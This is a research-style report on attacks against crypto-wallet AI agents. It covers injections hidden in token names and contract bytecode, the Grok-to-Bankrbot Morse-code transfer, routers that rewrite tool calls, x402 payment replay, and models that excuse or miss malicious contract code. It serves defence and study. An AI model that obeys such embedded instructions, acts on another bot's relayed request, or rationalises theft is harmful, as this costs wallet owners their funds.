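An agent that never opens a social media site still reads text written by strangers, because blockchains store it. The developer of a token contract chooses the token's name and symbol. Name services, which let people use a readable name in place of an address, allow the owner of a name to attach text records such as a description. A sender can put a message in a transaction's data field or, on some networks, in a memo. Contracts can also write text to an event log as they run. An agent may read any of these while checking a balance, looking up a payee or reviewing past payments. (Some attackers could go further and put instructions in a contract's bytecode.)

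BlockEden.xyz describes how an attacker could put instructions for an agent in token names, memos and event logs. In its example, an agent can request transactions through the tool server of Phantom, a widely used wallet. A token's description contains an instruction to swap all the wallet's USDC for a token the attacker controls. If the agent looks up the token and follows the instruction, the server carries out the swap, because it has full access to the wallet and no limits for individual tokens.

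This attack has been proposed, but no test of it is reported. Patlan and colleagues also include data derived from a blockchain in their definition of indirect injection, but the injections in their case study arrived through X, Discord and a database. Name-service records could in principle be used the same way, though that argument also rests on analogy.

The analogy is fairly strong. A language model processes a token's name like any other text, and the reply on X showed that a plain request in fetched text can be enough to make an agent move money. Address poisoners already deliver unwanted data to wallets in bulk. An attacker could deliver an instruction the same way, since a wallet's owner normally cannot refuse an incoming token.

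It is uncertain how often a model would obey instructions in on-chain text. The text usually reaches an agent inside a structured reply, with a label such as "name" or "symbol", which may make instructions look out of place. A developer can also cut a token's name to a few dozen characters before the model sees it, which is harder to do with a web page. But developers may forget that a balance lookup returns untrusted text. In the ElizaOS study, the team added the data tags to the X plugin, which doesn't protect other plugins. And nobody can get an on-chain message deleted by reporting it, as they could with a post on X.

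### The AgentKit disclosure

In February 2026, a security researcher who publishes as x402warden reported to Coinbase that an agent using AgentKit, the company's own toolkit for giving agents wallet functions, would execute transfers with no confirmation from a person. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) made the finding public in April.

The researcher set up an agent modeled on Coinbase's quickstart guide, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model and a wallet holding 0.0001 test ether on Base Sepolia, Base's test network. A message told the agent to transfer half of the ether to a given address immediately and without questions. The agent checked the balance and made the transfer. The researcher repeated this several times. x402warden also reports that the tested configuration allowed effectively unlimited token approvals and that the agent could reach functions for SSH,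 which is used to control other computers remotely. The post includes a transaction record for a transfer but not for an approval.

The demonstration shows less than the word "injection" suggests, because the researcher typed the instruction as the user's message, and a wallet agent is supposed to carry out its user's payment requests. The test shows that nothing else in that setup blocks a transfer once the model selects it, but not that a stranger could get the model to select one through a web page or a token name.

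That missing step would depend on what else the developer connects. Snyk's *coinbase-agentkit* (2026), an automated audit of a third-party AgentKit skill, warned that the toolkit's functions for X and Farcaster expose an agent with direct access to money to user-written posts. The ElizaOS agent that paid a stranger on X also had access to both money and users' posts. The instruction can also come from another agent. Bankrbot, a trading bot with wallets, received one from the chatbot Grok.

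According to x402warden, Coinbase validated the report, paid a $2,000 bounty and rated the severity medium. The researcher thought the rating was too low because the exposed functions went beyond the wallet. The post mentions no patch, and its recommendations, such as human confirmation for payments and safer defaults in the examples, are for frameworks in general. x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026), a version of the post with the same date, refers to Coinbase only as "an affected vendor".

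Coinbase already offered a control that could have limited such transfers. Its *CDP Wallet Policies* page, which predates the disclosure, describes rules that the company's infrastructure enforces each time a wallet signs, such as a cap of 1 ether or a restriction to one trading pool. The rules work only if a developer sets them and uses a wallet that supports them. A cap of 1 ether would not have protected the researcher's wallet, which held only 0.0001 ether.

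### False news with no instruction in it

An attacker can give an agent false information instead of an instruction. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this on agents that trade US stocks. Their main agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, received market data and news for one of 15 companies and chose to buy, sell or hold. Adding a fabricated news item changed the decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for injected commands such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Two short items, one reporting the arrest of a chief executive and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. Injection filters do not address this because they look for text that tries to command the model, and a false news report contains no command. It can even match a true report word for word.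 The agent does what the attacker wants by correctly following its own instructions to act on news.

The agents responded more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Filtering out such signs would not solve the problem, because genuine breaking news has them too. Checking whether an independent source confirms the report is more promising, but a fast trader may not want to wait. Using a stronger model gave only partial protection. On the five strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, about the same as the older GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but better reasoning alone is not enough to establish whether a newly reported arrest took place.

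The gap between false news and injected commands may not hold for other designs. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which several agents analyse the market and pass their conclusions to a final decision-maker. The tests covered Bitcoin and four US stocks over the first three months of 2026, and the researchers tampered with 10% of the news articles or social media posts the agents read. Fabricated articles steered 19% to 22% of the decisions the attacker wanted to change, and instructions hidden in posts steered 24% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Na and colleagues counted only decisions that moved to the attacker's chosen action, whereas Wang and Saxena counted any change.

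An attacker who fakes news about a large company needs money in the market to profit from the agent's trade. This can be easier with cryptocurrency, because the attacker can create a token and hold most of the supply. Patlan and colleagues describe but do not test a scheme in which many fake accounts praise a token until agents that follow social media buy it, and the attacker then sells. The agent signs an ordinary purchase at the market price from a genuine exchange contract, so the transaction would pass checks on the recipient and the approval.

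## How can an intermediary pass an attacker's instruction to the agent that signs?

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent with the wallet read the attacker's text directly. The text can also arrive through a relay, an intermediary that passes content from one party to another. A relay may be another agent, a service that forwards requests to a language model, or a service that processes payments.

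The software around a signer usually checks that a message came from the expected relay, but this check doesn't show who wrote the message or whether the relay changed it. An encrypted connection doesn't help, because it protects a message only between two machines, and the relay is one of them.

### Grok and Bankrbot

Bankrbot is an account on X that carries out cryptocurrency requests written in ordinary language, such as launching or sending a token. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on the same site. On 4 May 2026, a user got Grok to post a payment request, and Bankrbot responded by sending that user 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet.

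Grok had a wallet because Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, creates one for every X account that interacts with it. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), a user asked Grok to name a new token on 7 March 2025. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched the token through Bankrbot. Grok counted as the token's creator, so its wallet received trading fees, which came to more than $600,000 within about a week.

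BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said no one at xAI administered the wallet. In practice, Grok's posts therefore controlled the wallet, and anyone on X could influence those posts by asking Grok a question.

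The attack began with the wallet's permissions. The wallet held a membership token for Bankr Club, the service's programme for heavy users, and this token apparently unlocked wider transfer powers. Sources disagree on how the token got there. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave it to the wallet, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker "reportedly" sent it. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says only that the attacker had found the token in the wallet beforehand. None of them quotes Bankr about this. If the attacker did send the token, the permission system had a serious flaw, because a stranger could widen the wallet's powers by sending it a token.

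The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens. Bankrbot correctly identified the reply as coming from Grok's account, but it wrongly treated the translation as a request from the wallet's owner and made the transfer on Base.

The attacker's message has been deleted, so it is unclear how far Grok was deceived. Bankr called the attack a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction, while CryptoSlate describes Grok as a helpful decoder. If Grok was only translating, training it to refuse payment requests might not have helped, because it would not have seen the message as a payment request. The Morse code could also have got the request past a filter that searches incoming posts for suspicious English phrases, though the request was in plain English by the time it reached Bankrbot.

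Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The recipient soon sold the tokens. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

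Bankr had dealt with the same problem a year earlier. On the day DRB launched, a user manipulated Grok into sending about 4 ether of its fees. Bankr Club did not exist yet, so that transfer cannot have depended on a membership token. Bankr's co-founder then announced that the bot "will no longer be responding to Grok", to protect Grok's future fees. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* attributes the block instead to the 17 tokens that resulted from Grok's exchanges with the bot.

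0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, which was meant to stop injections from passing between language models. The developers did not carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent, so it was no longer in force in May 2026.

Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also offers account owners a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies on X, and restrictions on API keys, the credentials that let other software use an account. The switch would have stopped this attack if somebody had turned it on, but nobody was managing Grok's wallet. Restrictions on API keys would not have stopped it, because the request came through a public post. The block on Grok does not cover other accounts that have a Bankr wallet and repeat strangers' words, such as a translation bot.

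### Routers that can rewrite a model's reply

Many agents connect to their language model through a router, a service that offers models from several providers under one account. Developers choose routers for convenience or lower prices, or because a provider restricts access in their region. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read everything that passes through, including the owner's instructions, replies from tools, and any passwords or keys they contain.

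The router can also change the model's reply. Suppose a model produces a call to the wallet's transfer tool to send 50 USDC to a supplier. The router could replace the supplier's address with one its operator controls and leave the rest unchanged. The agent's software would receive a correctly formatted call and have no original to compare it with. Since the attacker does not need to manipulate the model, even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent this attack.

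Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this behaviour in 428 routers. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the test procedure. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox and executed every tool call that came back. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a call into an attacker-controlled command or software package. They also passed credentials through the routers and monitored whether anyone used them.

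| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected only when a trigger was met (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Took ether using a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code. Paid routers did no better than free ones, but only one of the 28 paid routers injected code, which is too few cases for a real comparison. The sample covers the cheap end of the market, mostly routers from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and leaves out enterprise and invitation-only services, so the 2% should not be applied to routers in general.

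The router that took the ether only had to read a private key that passed through it in plain text. Someone later used the key to empty the account, which held less than $50. Keeping the key away from the model would have prevented this theft, but an attacker who rewrites a payment call does not need the key. The injections that Liu and colleagues observed targeted a coding agent's commands and software packages, not payment addresses, so address swapping remains an inference from what a router can do.

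A short trial is poor evidence that a router is safe, as the two routers with triggers show. One began injecting code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent appeared to be running commands without human approval and was working on a project written in Rust or Go. Other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off.

A router with an honest operator can still expose its customers, because routers often buy access from other routers. A customer chooses only the first router and cannot see the others. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and outsiders found them and used them in chains that carried other people's traffic. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, the units of text that models process, and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions,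 the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so a rewritten command would probably have run immediately.

### What the agent's side can check

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router for research and connected it to four agent frameworks. None of the frameworks checked whether a reply matched what the provider had sent. One of them was OpenClaw, whose model may control private keys directly.

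The team then used artificial examples to test defences that an agent's developer could add without the provider's help. A gate that blocked downloads and software packages from outside an approved list stopped every injection and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by placing their code on an approved site. Another program, which scored replies for suspicious features, caught 89% of plain injections and about half of the disguised ones, but also flagged 6.7% of harmless replies.

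These defences would not transfer easily to payments. A thief's address looks as random as a supplier's, so a scoring program has little to detect, though a wallet that pays only approved recipients could refuse the payment. Asking another model to review the reply also depends on the reply being the one the provider produced, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out. A reviewing model that receives only the altered call may find nothing wrong with it.

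Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies, though they knew of no major provider that did so. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments and a fresh number chosen by the agent's software, which would verify the signature before running the tool. A router could not change a payee without invalidating the signature, but it could still read a key and use it later.

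### A study that found no injections

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked the routers for code and installation instructions and screened 3,332 responses for malicious packages, commands and web addresses. Automated checks flagged about a hundred responses, including some from the official services, and human reviewers judged all the flagged responses harmless.

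This does not contradict the earlier study. If 2.1% of routers inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random selection of 20 would contain no such router about 65% of the time:

(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The responses came from only 20 services, so their number matters less than it seems to. The routers also came from a different part of the market, because Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accepted cards or PayPal and excluded any that required cryptocurrency. Their requests were harmless and self-contained, with no secrets to steal, and the researchers never executed a returned command, so a router that attacks only autonomous sessions could have passed their tests.

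Four routers returned tool calls although the request had disabled tool use. One router returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a dummy tool with no function. The official services returned none, and neither did the routers when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the routers had added the calls or the services behind them had ignored the setting. In either case, a developer who disables a payment tool for a request should also make the agent's own software refuse any call to that tool in the response.

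Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did for identical requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens and two of the routers counted 4,416. The routers could have silently added their own standing instructions to each request, or they could have inflated the token counts. Added instructions are not necessarily malicious, and the router with the largest surplus seemed to be using a wrapper designed for coding agents. But the owner of a wallet agent would not know what the added instructions were.

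### Attested routers

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that prevents its own operator from reading or changing the traffic. Only a small program inside a hardware enclave handles readable text. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which receives encrypted data and usage figures.

The customer has to be sure that the enclave is running the right program, so the operator publishes the source code. The customer inspects the code, compiles it and records a fingerprint of the result. At the start of each session, the enclave's hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of the running program's fingerprint. Software on the customer's machine compares the two fingerprints and sends nothing if they differ. If they match, the enclave passes requests and replies along unchanged, and it sends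 requests only to providers whose addresses are part of the inspected program.

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: rewriting a tool call, swapping a software package for a look-alike, rewriting only when a trigger is met, and scanning the traffic for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

AEGIS adds little delay compared with a call to a model, which typically takes around a second. For a small request, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay program outside an enclave. Checking the attestation takes another 12 milliseconds per session. Large requests add more delay, about 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes.

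The larger burden is inspecting the program, which is necessary because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is malicious. The part that needs inspecting is only 851 lines long, short enough for a customer or a coding agent to read. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the program's security rules as a test, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Someone has to repeat the inspection whenever the operator changes that part of the program.

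AEGIS leaves several risks open:

- The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and earlier research has shown that an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct a model's reply from these.
- Physical attacks on the enclave, and attacks that exploit details of how the processor works, are outside the design's scope.
- The prototype covers one router, so it does not secure a chain of them.
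- AEGIS assumes an honest provider and model. If a planted web page persuades the model to pay a thief, the enclave faithfully delivers the harmful call.

Customers also cannot add this protection to a router whose operator doesn't offer it. They can only use a router that has it or connect to the provider directly.

### Paying through x402 and receiving nothing

With x402, the payment protocol for web requests, the relay carries the agent's signature to the blockchain. A seller usually passes the signed payment to a facilitator, which checks it and submits it to the chain. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three facilitators handled about 71% of x402 volume in May 2026.

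In the common form of x402 payment, the agent signs an authorisation that fixes the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a number that can be used only once. It does not say who may submit the payment. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, showed how this can leave the agent with nothing for its money:

1. The agent sends the signed authorisation with its request.
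2. Someone who can read the request, such as the operator of a proxy or logging system in front of the seller's server, copies the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain first.
3. The token contract moves the money to the seller and marks the number as used.
4. The facilitator then submits the same authorisation, which fails because the number has been used.
5. The seller's server sees the failure and again replies "payment required".

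The team ran this attack against a live service on Base's test network, and it cost the paying account 0.0001 test USDC. They wanted to show that the attack was possible and did not measure how often it would succeed.

An outsider has little to gain from this attack. The signature fixes the payee, so the attacker cannot redirect the money, and submitting the transaction costs around a cent. A more likely motive is sabotage, such as making a competitor's service look unreliable. The agent loses the price of one request, and may lose more if it treats the second "payment required" reply as a new bill and signs again.

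To prevent this, the authorisation can name the facilitator and the contract can reject submissions from anyone else. One of the x402 contracts that Li and colleagues examined already does this. Ling and colleagues note that when another contract submits the authorisation, the standard behind the common form of payment recommends a version that only the payee can submit and warns against one that anyone can submit. The x402 specification nevertheless requires the version that anyone can submit.

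Most of the other known x402 attacks harm the seller. Ling and colleagues take a dishonest shopper as their main attacker.

| Flaw | What the attacker gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivers before the payment is final | Goods whose payment later disappears from the chain | Up to 5.18% of requests in a simulation that assumed a 5% chance of reversal |
| The server doesn't record used payments | Many deliveries for one payment | 248 deliveries for one payment on a live test service |
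| A web cache stores the paid response | Free copies for later visitors | All 1,000 unpaid requests succeeded through one proxy set to cache |
| The signature doesn't name the item | A different item at the same price | Ling and colleagues found the necessary check missing or inadequate in several official software kits |

The first three results come from Li and colleagues. Sellers can prevent repeated deliveries by recording each payment before they release anything, and can mark paid responses so that caches do not store them. Waiting for more blocks reduces the risk that a payment is reversed, but it delays the buyer. In the simulation, waiting for 12 blocks took about 25 seconds, which is long for a purchase such as a weather report.

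Li and colleagues' remaining attack harms the buyer before any payment begins. Agents can find sellers through a directory, which passes along names and descriptions that the sellers wrote themselves. The team imitated such a directory, using a public catalogue of x402 services, and added one malicious seller with a carefully worded listing to each of 12 categories. Three language models each chose from shortlists of up to ten sellers and picked the malicious one in 69% to 72% of decisions. A single plainer fake listing was chosen 27.5% of the time, but five of them together won 60.2% of the choices. Competition made the fakes less successful. In the crowded cryptocurrency category, five fakes won at most 20% of any model's choices, compared with 93% for document services.

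## Can an agent recognise a malicious contract?

An agent can lose money even when its instructions are legitimate and reach it unaltered, because the contract it calls may be designed to steal from users. Anyone can publish a contract on Ethereum, and the network runs the code whatever it does. A cautious agent might therefore read the code before signing.

Developers write a contract's source code in a language such as Solidity, with named functions and comments. A compiler turns it into bytecode, the string of numbers that the network runs. Bytecode is always public, but source code is public only if the developer releases it. Developers usually do this through a block explorer such as Etherscan, which compiles the source and checks that the result matches the bytecode on the chain. Without verified source code, the agent has only the bytecode to read.

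### Flawed contracts and malicious contracts

A malicious contract is written to harm the people who use it, whereas a flawed contract contains a mistake that an outsider exploits against the developer's wishes. Research on AI and contract security has mostly dealt with flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), for example, reports that the best agent found 47.5% of the flaws in a curated benchmark and 65% of those behind real incidents. It did not measure how often agents report flaws that don't exist.

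Being good at finding mistakes in contracts may not help an agent recognise malicious ones, which need not contain any mistakes. Schefold (2026), in *The Deception Delta*, ran two well-known flaw-finding programs, Slither and Mythril, on a set of malicious contracts, and neither identified the theft mechanism in any of them. Each step looked harmless by itself, but together the steps emptied the contract.

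Honest developers use many of the same functions as thieves, for example to pause withdrawals in an emergency, charge a fee or replace faulty code. Schefold therefore counts a contract as harmful only if it gives a privileged party a working way to take other people's deposits. A wallet owner may want a stricter rule, because someone who steals an honest developer's key gains the developer's powers.

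### How malicious contracts take money

An agent that trades or deposits funds may meet several types:

- A hidden withdrawal function lets the author take what others have deposited. In Schefold's examples it is part of a vault, a contract that holds users' deposits, and it can look like routine bookkeeping.
- A fake exchange pool imitates a contract that people use to swap tokens, and keeps what they pay in.
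- A contract with replaceable code, known as a proxy, holds assets at one address and runs code stored at another. Its owner can switch it to different code, including code that steals.
- A token with a raisable fee deducts a share of each transfer, and its owner can increase the share after people have bought.
- A honeypot token lets ordinary users buy it but not sell it.

Both models in Ghosh's tests ignored a promoted fake pool. But a genuine pool offers little protection if the token itself is fraudulent. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tokens that follow the standard token interface but hide harmful behaviour in their code. Besides blocking sales and raising fees, these tokens let their owners create unlimited new tokens, destroy or alter other people's balances, or write false entries in the event log. In one token, a function with the ordinary name decreaseAllowance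 could switch off transfers. An agent that read only the transfer function would see that it checks a stored value, but not that another function could change that value.

Honeypots are common in at least one part of the market. Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, examined 3,677 events in which organisers on Telegram told subscribers, who hoped to sell after the price rose, to buy a particular token at once. The token was a honeypot in 2,629 of the events (71.5%). Investors lost about $7.2 million in these events, and the tokens' creators made a profit in 99.3% of them. Nearly all the events took place on BNB Smart Chain between 2021 and early 2025.

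A token called VAULT shows how this works. An exchange pool holds reserves of two assets and sets the price from their ratio. If the pool holds x of one asset and y of the other, a buyer who pays in an amount Δx should receive, ignoring the exchange's own fee:

Δy = y × Δx / (x + Δx)

VAULT's creator put 10 BNB (the chain's currency) and 120,000 VAULT into a pool. At that point, 0.1 BNB should have bought about 1,188 VAULT, but the token contract delivered tokens only to addresses the creator had approved. After the announcement on Telegram, 33 other addresses paid in 5.74 BNB, about $1,589, and received nothing. The creator later withdrew the money from the pool.

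An agent that looked at VAULT's trading history would have seen successful sales, because the creator had traded the token back and forth before the announcement. Accounts that the restrictions did not affect, such as the creator's, produced 92.6% of the sales by value across all the honeypots. Past sales are therefore poor evidence that a new buyer will be able to sell.

### Testing a token without reading its code

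Cernera and colleagues identified the honeypots by trying them out. Their program, HoneyCheck, copies the state of the chain, buys the token on the copy and tries to sell it. It also compares the amount received in each trade with the amount that the pool's formula predicts:

hidden fee = (expected amount − received amount) / expected amount

| Result of the trial | Events |
|---|---|
| The sale failed immediately | 1,902 |
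| The sale worked immediately after the purchase but failed seconds later | 273 |
| The token blocked the approval that the exchange needs for a sale | 120 |
| A fee of more than 90% on the purchase | 288 |
| A fee of more than 90% on the sale | 46 |

Reselling a token immediately after buying it does not expose every honeypot. Cernera and colleagues found 191 more honeypot tokens when they waited ten seconds between purchase and sale than when they did not wait. They found no others with longer waits of up to ten minutes.

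HoneyCheck flagged 1,676 of 1,859 tokens that other researchers had labelled as honeypots, or 90.2%. It raised no false alarms on 967 tokens from an exchange's reviewed list. It cannot catch a token whose owner waits for a purchase and then blocks that buyer. It also tests only whether a token can be sold. A vault with a hidden withdrawal function would pass such a test because nothing goes wrong until the owner calls the function, so finding it requires understanding the code.

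### Reading a contract from its bytecode

Schefold works for the state criminal police of Baden-Württemberg in Germany. In the study's scenario, an investigator finds a suspicious contract with no published source code and asks a language model for a first opinion. An agent checking an unfamiliar contract before signing is in much the same position.

Schefold built 13 contracts for the test. Nine contained a disguised theft mechanism, two contained an undisguised one, and two were harmless. Each of 22 models from seven providers was to examine every contract five times under each of six prompts, and 8,528 of the 8,580 planned runs produced a usable answer. In each run, the model received only the bytecode, with no source code, blockchain data or tools, and had one attempt to write an assessment with a risk rating from 1 to 5.

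The models described the theft mechanism correctly in 41.0% of runs on the undisguised contracts and 21.0% of runs on the disguised ones, a difference of 20.0 percentage points (95% CI 17.2 to 22.8). Even without a disguise, the models missed the theft in most runs. They also relied heavily on readable text. The two undisguised contracts had the same mechanism, but the models detected it in 49.8% of runs on the one with descriptive text and 32.1% of runs on the one with only generic error messages.

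| Disguise | Kind | Mechanism described | Share of those answers that called it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft split across functions, with a fake audit report | Misleading text | 49.4% | 62.9% |
| A notice that an authority has verified the contract | Embedded instruction | 30.1% | 1.0% |
| A message asking the model to examine different code | Embedded instruction | 28.4% | 0.5% |
| A label stating that the owner cannot take funds | Misleading text | 26.1% | 5.8% |
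| Key details kept in storage and loaded when the code runs | Structure | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Masked function identifier, shorter contract | Structure | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| Theft surrounded by more than 30 ordinary functions | Structure | 10.6% | 22.9% |
| Theft split across functions | Structure | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Masked function identifier, longer contract | Structure | 2.3% | 13.3% |

On average, models detected 11.1% of the thefts disguised by structure, 29.3% of those with embedded instructions and 37.7% of those with misleading text. Even false text gives a model something to read. To detect a structural disguise, the model has to trace the money through the bytecode, often across several functions.

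Most models detected less than 15% of the disguised thefts, but Claude Opus with extended reasoning detected 75.6% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning detected 51.5%. Claude Opus had also helped to write the contracts, and Schefold revised the disguises in response to what it noticed, so it was tested on disguises designed to evade it. As a check, Schefold had a model from another company write two new malicious contracts. A panel of 20 models detected 44% of the thefts with one contract and 37% with the other, within the range for the original set.

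The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because language models graded the answers. On 50 answers chosen to include many difficult cases, the main grader agreed with a human expert on 35. Two measures that need no grader show the same pattern, but with smaller effects. The share of answers that named the function behind the theft fell from 51.9% to 40.5%, and the share with a risk rating of 3 or more fell from 89.8% to 83.3%.

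The study is also limited by its sample of 13 contracts. Only two represented undisguised theft, so the gap was no longer statistically significant when Schefold allowed for differences between individual contracts. One of the disguised contracts could not have moved standard tokens in practice, though leaving it out barely changes the gap. The 20-point difference is reliable for these contracts and these models, but it can't be used to estimate how many malicious contracts in use would get past a check.

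### Describing the theft and calling it harmless

The contract with the fake audit report had the highest detection rate of the nine, but most of those detections would not have protected anyone. Its false documentation described the theft as a normal accounting method, in which the vault pays out its whole balance and is refilled by later deposits. Many models found the transfer and described it correctly but accepted the explanation, a response Schefold calls rationalisation.

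Two answers about this contract both stated that a settlement function clears all deposits from the accounts and sends the money to another address. One rated the contract 5, the highest risk, but the other rated it 2 and cited the fake audit as a sign of a legitimate project.

Of 660 answers about the contract, 121 described the theft and warned about it, while 205 described it and excused it. The main grader counted only 84 of those 205 as excuses and marked the rest, a different 121 answers, as missing the theft. A second grader reclassified those 121 as excuses. Under either grading, none of the 205 answers warned the reader.

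Schefold counts rationalised answers as detections because the model found the mechanism, but an agent's owner cares whether it warned of the danger. Counting only answers that recognised the danger lowers the detection rate for all disguised contracts from 21% to about 17%. The rate for misleading text falls from 37.7% to about 21%, below the rate for embedded instructions.

Models also rationalised without a fake audit. When a contract loaded its payment destination from storage, some models saw no function for changing the destination and assumed nobody could change it. Some took the complexity of a contract with many ordinary functions as a sign of a well-built project. Schefold also asked six strong models to rate how convincing various answers were before showing them the truth. The models rated rationalisations as more convincing than answers that had simply missed the theft.

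The fake audit did not mislead every model. Claude Opus without extended reasoning warned about the theft 90 percentage points more often when the false text was present than when the same kind of theft had no text around it, apparently because the text drew attention to a mechanism the model otherwise overlooked. Weaker models made most of the excuses, but extended reasoning raised the share of Claude Sonnet's detections that ended in an excuse from 6.4% to 13.5%.

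### False alarms

One of the harmless contracts was a vault with the same general design and owner-only function as the fake-audit contract, but no theft mechanism. Models wrongly reported a theft mechanism in 6.8% of runs on the vault. Schefold gives no separate rate for the other harmless contract, a simple token.

The risk ratings were much less useful than the written findings. Models rated the harmless vault 3 or higher in 69.3% of answers and the fake-audit contract 3 or higher in 69.2%, so a wallet that blocked contracts at that threshold would block both about equally often. The high ratings for the harmless vault had some basis, since its owner could pause it and restrict users, but they did not distinguish those powers from theft. A developer who uses a model as a checker should ask it who can move the deposits, through which function and to what address, and then verify the answer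 independently.

### Instructions inside a contract

A contract's author can include text in it that addresses any model reading the bytecode. Schefold tested two forms of this indirect prompt injection. One imitated a system message stating that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, had verified the contract. The other imitated a user who had pasted the wrong code and wanted the model to look instead at the bytecode of a harmless token, which the contract also included.

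The two contracts with embedded instructions used the same theft mechanism as the undisguised contract with descriptive text. Models found the mechanism in 49.8% of runs on the undisguised contract and in about 29% of runs on the other two.

Models often noticed the injection but still missed the theft it was hiding. Of 656 answers that missed the theft in these two contracts, 292 quoted the embedded text or identified it as an instruction or a trick. Grok 4 sometimes refused to analyse the contract. A refusal is safe only if the agent's software won't sign without an assessment.

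Warnings in the prompt made little difference. Two of the six prompts told the model to ignore instructions in the bytecode, and another warned that contracts may be deceptive. Across all six, the average detection rate for disguised thefts ranged from 19.4% to 22.6%. Telling models to ignore embedded instructions changed the average by about one percentage point at most, although it raised one model's detection rate by 12.7 points and lowered another's by 13.3. It also did not improve detection on the two contracts that contained embedded instructions.

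A checklist had a larger effect on some contracts. It made the model report on withdrawals, access control and hidden functions one by one. On the fake-audit contract it almost eliminated rationalisation and produced 32 correct warnings, more than any other prompt. But it also produced 45 answers that described a theft mechanism that did not exist, while the other prompts produced between 2 and 9. An agent that refused to sign after any report of theft would be safe whether the mechanism was real or invented, but it would also refuse many honest contracts if the model invented thefts in those too.

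### What source code changes

Schefold gave eight models the source code of eight contracts, six of them harmful. The models detected the theft in 235 of 240 runs, or 97.9%. With bytecode, they had detected it in 100 of 240, or 41.7%. They found the theft in all 40 runs on the fake-audit contract, though five answers rated the danger too low. They raised one false alarm in 40 runs on the harmless vault. The two contracts with masked function identifiers exist only as bytecode, so the source-code test did not include them.

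A model reading source code can compare a reassuring comment with what the function beside it does. Schefold cites an earlier study of 9,366 trials in which misleading comments barely changed how often models found flaws. In bytecode, however, the embedded text may be the only part a model can easily understand.

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested their system, TrapHunter, on the source code of a larger set of 269 malicious contracts that other people had published. TrapHunter traces each path through a contract and adds a link wherever one function depends on a value that another function can change. A language model then judges whether any departure from the usual token code is malicious. With three models from 2025, the system found 85.4% of the labelled traps on average, and 81.8% of its reports were correct. With GPT-5, removing the links between functions reduced the share it found of fees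 that could be raised from 76% to 26%.

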